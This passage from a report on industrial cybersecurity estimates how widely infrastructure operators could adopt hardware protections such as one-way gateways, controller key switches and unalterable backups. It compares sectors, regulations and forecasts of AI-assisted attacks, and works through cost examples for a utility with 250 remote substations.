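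Figures on equipment age are less direct. *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey of more than 1,600 security and operations leaders by Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products. Old OT equipment made it hard for 52 per cent of respondents to see everything on their networks, and 42 per cent called equipment they could not patch their biggest cybersecurity risk. These percentages do not measure how much equipment is old or unpatchable, since one obsolete controller in an otherwise modern plant could be an operator's biggest risk.

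POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 28 per cent of the British public sector's IT estate was "risky legacy" in 2024, one of the few such figures available for systems. The share may well be higher among industrial controllers, because they usually stay in service longer than office computers.

Old equipment limits only some of these measures. A gateway goes on the network cable, so it protects a 25-year-old controller as well as a new one. But verified boot is impossible on a computer whose firmware cannot check signatures.

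### Three tests for a site

Whether a site can adopt a measure depends on its equipment, its process and its staff:

- **Device:** does the equipment have the necessary switch, lock or signature check?
- **Process:** can the site still work with the restricted data flow, or without remote changes to its programs?
- **Access:** can staff reach the site soon enough to make changes by hand?

The device test is easy to pass for an outward gateway, because the gateway is a separate piece of equipment, but the process test is harder. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports the closest survey question, from a 2026 SANS survey of 696 practitioners. Only 15 per cent said their critical processes could keep producing safely under manual control, without central control systems, for more than 48 hours. Another 34 per cent said they were partly capable, 40 per cent did not know,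 and the remaining 11 per cent presumably could not.

A one-way gateway at a remote pumping station would block commands from the control centre. A plant with its own control room could adopt one more easily, because its automatic controls would be on the plant's side of the gateway.

No survey seems to have asked about access, so suppose that staff can reach 70 per cent of sites in time. If the 49 per cent who are fully or partly capable pass the process test, then out of 100 sites, 49 pass it and 70 per cent of those, about 34, also pass the access test. The result depends heavily on how one counts the unclear answers:

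| Who passes the process test | Share passing | Share of sites that could use a gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Only the fully capable | 15% | 11% |
| Fully or partly capable | 49% | 34% |
| As above, with "don't know" divided like the other answers | 82% | 57% |
| As above, with every "don't know" capable | 89% | 62% |

Changing the access figure affects the result less. With 49 per cent passing the process test, it is 25 per cent if staff can reach half of the sites and 44 per cent if they can reach nine-tenths.

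Multiplying the two shares also assumes that the tests are unrelated, which they probably are not. An unstaffed substation is both hard to reach and dependent on remote commands, so the same sites tend to fail both tests, and more sites pass both than the multiplication implies. If the overlap were complete, the result would be 49 per cent instead of 34.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the 40 per cent who did not know whether their plant could run by hand, and their managers may not know either. Zorz reports that every security chief who answered expected the plant to keep running if attackers took over the office network, though few had tested this. An operator can test it by disconnecting the incoming link during a planned exercise and seeing what stops working.

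### A range for each measure

The same method gives a rough range for the other measures. Figures marked with an asterisk are based on surveys, and the rest are assumptions.

| Measure | Device | Process | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outward one-way gateway | 100% | 15–82%* | 50–90% |
| Physical switch on controllers | 30–70% | 90–100% | 50–90% |
| Verified boot on plant computers | 30–58%* | 100% | 90–100% |
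| Read-only system disk | 60–90% | 30–70% | 50–90% |
| Unalterable backup | 66–91%* | 100% | 100% |

For controller switches, the device range is wide because some models have a key while others have only buttons or passwords, and nobody has published a count. The process figure is high because a locked controller still exchanges data. Verified boot needs few site visits because signed updates can arrive over the network. Visits are needed mainly when a machine fails to start. The 58 per cent figure is the share of respondents in the Palo Alto Networks survey who did not call unpatchable equipment their biggest risk, so it is only a loose guide to how many computers can check signatures.

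Read-only disks do badly on the process test because many plant computers seldom restart. For backups, Christopher found that 66 per cent of respondents had backup, recovery or failover procedures made for OT, while 9 per cent had no plans for recovering OT. The low end of the range therefore includes only organisations with these procedures, and the high end includes all those with any recovery plan.

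Multiplying the figures in each row gives the share that could adopt the measure with present equipment. The share after replacement is calculated on the assumption that every device passes. New local controls could also let partly capable sites run without incoming commands, which would raise the gateway's process range to 49–89 per cent.

| Measure | Already in use | Possible with present equipment | Possible after replacement |
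|---|---|---|---|
| Outward one-way gateway | 3–23% | 8–74% | 25–80% |
| Physical switch on controllers | No survey found | 14–63% | 45–90% |
| Verified boot on plant computers | No survey found | 27–58% | 90–100% |
| Read-only system disk | No survey found | 9–57% | 15–63% |
| Unalterable backup | About 11% | 66–91% | About 100% |

The 11 per cent for backups multiplies the 66 per cent by Object First's finding that 16 per cent of organisations had the strictest kind of backup protection. The two surveys had different respondents, and Object First did not ask about OT, so the true figure could be several times higher or lower.

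These ranges are too wide for planning a national programme, but they are useful for comparing the measures. Almost any operator could keep an unalterable backup now. Adopting verified boot depends almost entirely on buying newer computers. New equipment helps much less with gateways and read-only disks, because the obstacles are how the plant operates and how remote it is.

### Nuclear plants, grids, water utilities and hospitals

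An average over all infrastructure hides large differences between sectors. The table compares how an outward one-way link and hands-on changes would work in each sector.

| Sector | Outward one-way link | Staff on site | Most suitable measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | Works for plant systems | Always | All of them |
| Power stations | Usually works | Usually | Gateways, controller switches |
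| Substations | Blocks remote switching | Rarely | Signed firmware, backups |
| Water treatment works | Often works | Often, at large works | Gateways, controller switches |
| Pumping stations | Blocks remote commands | Rarely | Controller switches where visits are practical |
| Hospitals | Unsuitable for most clinical systems | Always | Verified boot, read-only workstations, backups |

Nuclear plants come closest to full adoption. A US federal regulation requires them to protect the computers used for safety, security and emergency response, but doesn't specify a technology. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Regulatory Guide 5.71 describes one acceptable design, in which systems are divided into several levels of protection and data may only flow out of the most protected ones. A plant can propose a different design. Once the commission approves a plant's security plan, the plant must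 follow it, so the guide's advice becomes binding on any plant whose plan adopts it.

Nuclear plants pass all three tests because each one has its own control room and round-the-clock staff. But the United States has only about 55 of them, compared with about 50,000 community water systems, so even universal adoption by nuclear plants would hardly change the share of all sites that use these measures.

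**Electricity grids** in the United States and much of Canada follow the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). The standards are compulsory for the high-voltage network, and regulators can fine companies that break them. The more important sites must control the entry points to their networks, and remote users must log in with a second factor and connect through an intermediate computer. The standards do not require one-way gateways.

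Under NERC's standards for the electricity grid, several requirements for medium-impact sites apply only if the site has external connectivity, which NERC defines as a two-way connection. A medium-impact power station that replaces its two-way link with an outward-only gateway therefore has fewer requirements to meet. Substations can seldom do this, because control centres must be able to open and close their breakers. Low-impact sites have lighter requirements, although since April 2026 they have had to control suppliers' remote access. The standards mostly don't cover the local networks that deliver electricity to homes.

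**Water utilities** face fewer technical requirements. A 2018 US law requires those serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cyber risks, and prepare an emergency plan, but lets them choose their protections. In 2026, attackers repeatedly hit exposed controllers in this sector. Many small utilities have no security specialist to design a one-way link, and a controller's key switch is simpler for them to use.

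Water utilities and grids are more likely to be able to adopt one-way gateways if they choose the boundary carefully. A gateway at each pumping station would cut the stations off from the control centre. A single gateway between the whole control network and the office lets the control centre and its stations keep communicating, but a worm that enters through one pumping station can still spread to the others.

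**Hospitals** depend on two-way exchange more than the other sectors. A doctor orders a scan, the scanner retrieves the patient's details, and the images return to the record. An outward gateway could protect a building's ventilation controls, but not this exchange. Hospitals also usually need the manufacturer's approval before changing the software on a medical device. Since 2023, US law has required makers of new connected devices to show regulators how they will handle vulnerabilities, but this does little for older scanners. Because hospitals have staff on site at all hours, they can replace discs, restart workstations and restore backups far more easily than a water company with pumping stations across a county.

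### Standards and laws that cover several sectors

IEC 62443 is an international series of standards for industrial security, voluntary unless a contract or law makes it compulsory. It calls for dividing a plant into zones and controlling the connections between them, and it defines four security levels according to the attacker's skill and resources. At the higher levels, a control system must be able to cut all communication across its boundary and keep operating in isolation, though a plant can meet the series without a data diode. The part on components requires embedded devices to check the integrity of their software at start-up, using a root of trust at the higher levels.

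AI may make the security levels that some plants have chosen out of date. A level 2 plant prepares for attackers with general skills, while a level 3 plant prepares for attackers who know industrial systems. If AI supplies that knowledge, as the NSA warned in its August advisory on Siemens controllers, an attacker with general skills becomes a level 3 threat.

A 2014 guide from France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, sorts industrial systems into three classes by the harm an attack could cause. It says a system in the highest class should have no connection to a public network, and hardware should ensure that data flows only outwards from it to systems in lower classes. The guide is a recommendation, but French law separately lets the government impose binding security rules on operators it designates as vital.

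The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to manufacturers, not to plant operators. From 11 December 2027, makers of connected products sold in the EU must protect programs and settings against unauthorised changes and provide security updates. The support period must reflect how long customers will use the product, and is normally at least five years. Manufacturers can comply with signed updates, so the law does not guarantee buyers a physical switch. It also does not require anyone to replace old controllers, because products already on the market are mostly outside its main requirements unless someone substantially modifies them. Medical devices covered by the EU's own medical rules are exempt.

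Compulsory rules probably help. Christopher reports that 58 per cent of respondents had at least one facility under mandatory cybersecurity rules. Regulated sites had about as many incidents as others but roughly half as many with financial losses or safety risks. Regulated sites may also differ in other ways, such as having more money and staff, so the rules may not explain the whole difference.

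### The British forecast for 2028

In a June 2026 lecture hosted by the think tank RUSI, Richard Horne, head of the UK's NCSC, forecast that by 2028 attackers would use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in the old technology of critical infrastructure. Accounts differ on how likely he said this was. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* gives the forecast as "likely", while ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks* quotes him as saying "highly likely". On the British government's scale for intelligence assessments, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 75 per cent and "highly likely" 80 to 90 per cent.

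The accounts also differ on the size of the threat. RUSI and Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) both include the words "at scale", but the sentence ITPro quotes does not. A single AI-assisted attack on one old controller would be enough to fulfil ITPro's version.

The agency's annual review in November added a separate forecast that attackers are highly likely to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028 (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). Neither forecast mentions malware that copies itself, so neither is a prediction of an AI worm.

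Old equipment is already easy to attack without AI. In October 2026, hackers raised the temperature of refrigerators in French supermarkets, and food thawed. Horne said that the systems no longer received updates, were directly connected to the internet and had default passwords, and that AI had played no part (ABC News, *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says*, 2026). According to the review, attackers will probably use AI more to extend known methods than to find new kinds of vulnerability, which would make neglected systems like these the obvious targets.

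Most old equipment will still be in use at the end of 2028. If controllers last 20 years and owners replace them at a steady rate, only about 10 per cent will be new by then, or about 7 per cent if they last 30 years. The Cyber Resilience Act's main requirements will have applied for just over a year. Most operators will therefore still be using their current equipment during the forecast period, which favours measures that work without changing an old device: taking it off the internet, using its key switch where it has one, putting a gateway in front of it where the process allows, and keeping a copy of its program that nobody can alter.

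## What the measures cost

Hardware protection can cost little to buy, because many computers and controllers already have locks that their owners leave off. Operating it often costs more, because someone has to drive to a site to do work that used to take minutes over the network.

### Prices for each measure

In the table, figures with an asterisk come from published prices or evaluations, and the rest are assumptions. Labour costs $72 an hour, a rate that OPSWAT's *Data Diodes* gives in its summary of a US defence department evaluation. OPSWAT now sells the diodes that were evaluated.

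| Measure | Purchase | Setting up | Later costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-protected firmware | Included in many computers | $72 a machine (one hour) | A visit for each locked update |
| Verified boot | Included in most recent PCs; $1,500 for a new PC | $144 a machine (two hours) | Testing of boot updates |
| Measured boot with remote attestation | $10,000 for a verifier | $2,880 (40 hours) | $3,700 a year (an hour a week) |
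| Physical switch on a PLC | Included in many models | A few minutes on site | A visit for each program change |
| Small data diode | $3,200–5,000* | Up to $72 (under an hour*) | $0–1,000 a year |
| Large one-way gateway | Over $100,000* | $2,880 (40 hours) | $10,000 a year |
| Read-only system disk | $300 for a write blocker | $576 (eight hours) | A new image for each update |
| Unalterable backup on tape | $5,000 for a drive | $1,152 (16 hours) | $2,900 a year (tapes and half an hour a week) |

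Of these measures, data diodes vary most in price. *Tactical Data Diodes in Industrial Automation and Control Systems* (Scott, 2015) puts industrial gateways at more than $100,000, but Scott built a bare one-way link from $110 of parts. It lacked the proxy software that makes a gateway usable with ordinary industrial protocols. Owl Cyber Defense's *7 Myths About Data Diodes* advertises a small model for $3,200 when bought in volume.

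Owl also says that its diodes need no software updates and often run for ten years without maintenance. But the US Bureau of Reclamation renewed a yearly software support contract for Owl diodes in March 2026, according to Govly's *Award for OWL Cyber Defense Data Diode Software Support Renewal* (2026). A British government contract for diode support cost £9,844 for 16 months from December 2016, or about £7,400 a year, according to UK Construction Media's *CCIS16A35 Provision of Data Diode Support*. The notice doesn't list the number of devices, so the cost per device is unknown.

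### The US defence department's evaluation of low-cost diodes

The department's Environmental Security Technology Certification Program (ESTCP) wanted a safe way to collect data from the equipment that heats, powers and supplies water to military buildings. Diodes could do this, but SERDP-ESTCP's *2021 ESTCP Project of the Year Award for Installation Energy and Water* says they often cost more than $100,000 per connection. The American company Fend had developed one that cost a twentieth as much, about $5,000.

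The evaluation ran from August 2019 to 2022. Fend, the manufacturer, led it with support from the US Army Corps of Engineers, according to CSIAC, a defence department information centre. Fend therefore helped to judge its own product, although separate military teams carried out the attacks on it.

Fend lists six objectives for the diode, which had to isolate the protected equipment completely, let it run normally, work with different makes of equipment, be easy to install, deliver data to the chosen network and cost less than the alternatives.

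Engineers tested the diode's compatibility at an Army laboratory in Champaign, Illinois. It carried data in three common building and industrial protocols (Modbus, BACnet and LonTalk) and transferred files. It then ran continuously while connected to working buildings at the laboratory. Fend's *ESTCP Data Diode Evaluation Project* (2022) reports that the connected equipment worked normally and that installing the diode took at least 90 per cent less time and money than installing older ones.

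An Army team at Redstone Arsenal and a Navy team at Port Hueneme tried to send data backwards through the diode and to disable it, but both teams failed. Dunn and Patel (2021), in *Physical Cybersecurity*, sum up the result as "performed as expected" without describing the attacks.

According to SERDP-ESTCP, the evaluation also found that some projects would need extra equipment to convert their data, others would exceed the diode's capacity, and designs that need a two-way connection may not suit a diode at all.

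OPSWAT gives the cost comparison:

| Alternative to a diode | Cost of the alternative | Time for the diode to pay for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Staff carrying discs or drives | $2,100–10,000 a year | 0.5–2.4 years |
| New industrial firewall | $3,000, then $600–2,000 a year | 1–4 years |
| Firewall already installed | $600–2,000 a year | 2.5–8.3 years |
| Separate network for equipment | $5,000–12,500 per facility, plus any fibre between sites at about $27,000 a mile | Immediate |
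| Direct wiring to each control point | $30,000–50,000 | Immediate |

The bottom of the first range is for burning one disc a day, which takes about five minutes. At $72 an hour, that comes to $2,190 a year.

The payback times appear to assume that the diode costs nothing to run. Dividing $5,000 by $2,000 and by $600 gives the payback times of 2.5 and 8.3 years for a firewall already installed. A diode that cost $600 a year to support would never pay for itself against the cheapest of those firewalls. The comparison is more convincing for discs and direct wiring, because the savings are larger and neither gives staff the two-way access that a firewall does.

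### A utility with 250 remote sites

Suppose a utility has 250 unstaffed substations, each with one controller whose firmware only someone on site can unlock. The number comes from a Danish tender to connect about 250 substations, described in Stotles' *Procurement of Operation Network (retendering)*.

Labour costs $72 an hour, as before. The other inputs are assumptions:

- A remote update takes 15 minutes of staff time per site, or $18.
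- A special visit takes two hours of driving and one of work, plus $40 for the vehicle, or $256.
- An update during a routine inspection adds one hour, or $72.

| Updates a year | Remote | Special visits | During inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4,500 | $64,000 | $18,000 |
| 4 | $18,000 | $256,000 | $72,000 |
| 12 | $54,000 | $768,000 | $216,000 |

The time that updates take may matter more than their cost. Five technicians who each visit two sites a day would need 25 working days to update all 250 sites. The utility would need 125 technicians to finish in one day.

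The lock could still pay for itself by preventing an attack like the one that disabled controllers at Polish wind and solar farms. If a replacement controller costs $4,000, replacing all 250 would cost about $1.06 million, including the visits. With one update a year, special visits cost $59,500 more than remote updates, so the lock breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of losing every controller by 5.6 percentage points. With monthly updates, it would have to lower that chance by 67 points. Updating during inspections reduces the break-even figures to 1.3 and 15 points. The calculation leaves out the cost of an outage, and including it would favour the lock.

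Legitimate updates can also make controllers unusable. If one update in a hundred fails, each round disables two or three controllers. A technician on site notices at once and may have a spare, whereas a remote team has to send someone. A faulty update can also spread quickly if staff send it to every site at once. SERDP-ESTCP describes another defence department trial, with a central patching service that in many cases updates all systems at once. Updating a few sites first limits the damage, and technicians who visit each site have to work gradually anyway.

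### Remote diagnosis and emergencies

A key switch in the run position hinders diagnosis only slightly, because engineers can usually still read the controller's data, though they can't test changes to its program. An outward diode is more restrictive because, although readings still arrive, nobody can request a detailed log or restart a failed device from the office. Someone has to visit the site for each such fault, and if only the manufacturer's specialist can repair it, the trip may cost thousands of dollars.

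Some substations have no network connection, so installing a data diode would not take one away. Jensen (2021), in *Why Consider Data Diodes for Substations?*, explains that this was true of many sites of the Western Area Power Administration, a US federal utility, where engineers could not remotely obtain fault records or security monitoring data. An ordinary two-way link would have brought 37 more regulatory requirements for the equipment and given attackers new routes in. A diode would make remote diagnosis easier at these sites, and the utility was planning a pilot that would use one to help locate faults.

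Delays are most serious in an emergency. The City of Savannah gives faster emergency response as a reason for connecting the controls of its wastewater plants. In the example above, a site with a diode and no local control room would wait at least an hour for a technician. If a storm disrupted 20 such sites and the five technicians returned to base between visits, the last sites would wait ten hours. A key switch doesn't cause this delay, because operators can still send ordinary commands to a locked controller.

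### Locks and the patch wave

AI is increasing the number of fixes that owners have to install. A year ago Microsoft fixed about 100 flaws a month. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs, 2026) reports that the company fixed more than 1,400 on 13 October 2026 and credited language models with finding so many. Microsoft fixed another 1,093 in November, bringing the year's total above 5,100, according to *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs, 2026).

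The UK NCSC warned of a wave of patches on 1 May, and The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* quotes the agency's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, on the coming "rush of software updates". The agency told organisations to start with systems that face the internet and to automate updates where possible. It also warned that some old technology may no longer be viable. According to SQ Magazine, the advice on automatic updates extends to embedded devices, the small computers built into other equipment. These devices cannot update automatically if someone has to unlock their write protection by hand.

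Attackers also need less time to exploit a flaw. The Stack's *Microsoft shatters Patch Tuesday record with nearly 1,000 fixes released* (2026) says the AI models released this year can find flaws on a large scale and sometimes exploit them quickly. The Toronto and Cambridge worm could exploit newly published flaws, so a 25-day round of visits would leave many sites exposed.

The monthly totals overstate the conflict. Most of Microsoft's fixes are for ordinary computers and servers, and a locked controller doesn't stop anyone from patching those. Read-only system disks slow such patches, particularly where each machine starts from its own disc. Attackers are also known to have exploited few of the flaws. By mid-October, Microsoft had released more than 4,000 fixes that year, while CISA had added only 26 Microsoft entries to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. Tyler Reguly of the security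 company Fortra, whom Krebs quotes, recommends patching the catalogued flaws first. But a flaw enters the catalogue only after someone has noticed an attack, and an AI worm may exploit flaws that aren't yet listed.

Even unlocked machines don't get every patch at once. Krebs (2026), in *Microsoft Plugs Nearly 1,000 Security Holes*, reports that many organisations struggle to test and install so many fixes. Whitehouse has also argued that faster patching has limits. According to the notes to Risky Business' *NCSC’s Ollie Whitehouse on surviving the "bugpocalypse"*, he wants organisations to expose less to the internet and design their networks better.

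Supporters of hardware protection can reply that isolated equipment needs fewer urgent patches. Of the flaws Microsoft fixed in November, 535 let an attacker gain more privileges on a machine, which usually helps only someone who can already run a program there. If nobody can reach the machine, the patch can often wait for the next inspection. That reasoning depends on several conditions:

- **No hostile data can reach the flaw.** A diode does not stop an infected USB stick, laptop or neighbouring machine.
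- **The lock covers the likely damage.** A key switch may prevent changes to a controller's program, but a flaw that crashes the controller can still stop the pump.
- **The flaw is not in the protection itself.** Owners of the Waterfall gateway, for example, had good reason to fix its management console quickly.

A write-protected device on an open network fails the first condition, because a worm can reinfect it after every restart. Isolation matters most when the faulty code is in read-only memory, where nobody can patch it.

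### Savings from faster recovery

Unalterable backups don't slow patching, and they can save a lot if an attack succeeds. Energy-Storage.news' *Single 100MW BESS outage could cause a US$1.2 million monthly loss* estimates that an outage at a large grid battery could cost $1.2 million a month, or about $40,000 a day. The estimate may be high, because the companies behind it want operators to spend more on security.

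The tape backup in the first table costs about $4,100 a year, with the drive and setup costs spread over five years. If it shortened an outage of the battery by five days, it would save $200,000, enough to pay for itself if such an attack happened once in about 49 years. At half the estimated daily loss, the attack would have to happen once in about 24 years. A small pumping station loses much less income when it stops, so its owner would have to weigh the price of the backup against the cost of running the station by hand or the harm to customers.

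### Cheaper defences

The cheapest steps address the ways attackers most often got in during 2025 and 2026. Changing a default password remotely might take 15 minutes, so doing it at all 250 substations would cost $4,500. Disconnecting a controller from the public internet might take four hours, which would cost $72,000 across the utility, and sites that still need remote access would also need a private connection. Giving 40 engineers security keys as a second login factor would cost $2,000, assuming $50 per key. Low-cost diodes for all 250 sites would cost $1.25 million before installation and would cut the substations off from the control centre's commands.

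Dividing a network into segments can be expensive. In June 2025 the city of Fresno in California approved spending up to $336,087 to separate the control network of its water system from its business network. The money would pay for firewalls at one treatment works, intrusion detection and six switches to connect the water system's sites (White and Braun, 2025, *Approve the purchase of Cisco Secure Firewalls*). The same sum would buy 67 low-cost diodes, but Fresno was also replacing obsolete equipment, and its sites can still exchange data in both directions.

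Two other American cities paid for general upgrades to their control systems, and the share that went on labour differed greatly:

- Riverside Public Utilities' *Purchase Order with Insight Public Sector Inc. of Irvine, California* (2019) proposed $220,024 for two power plants, most of it for equipment and software. Consultants had tested the networks three years earlier. They failed to get in from outside, but their tests from inside led to five recommendations.
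- The City of Miramar (2024) considered spending $793,205 on security services for its control system and $159,015 on computers and licences.

OPSWAT estimates that a firewall bought for $3,000 to $5,000 costs between $9,000 and $25,000 over ten years, including updates and licences. A $5,000 diode with $1,000 a year for support would cost $15,000 over the same period, so price is a weak reason to choose the firewall for a link that only has to carry readings out. If the site needs remote commands, a firewall with strong login checks is the more practical choice. Turning the controller's key to run adds protection and requires only a site visit.
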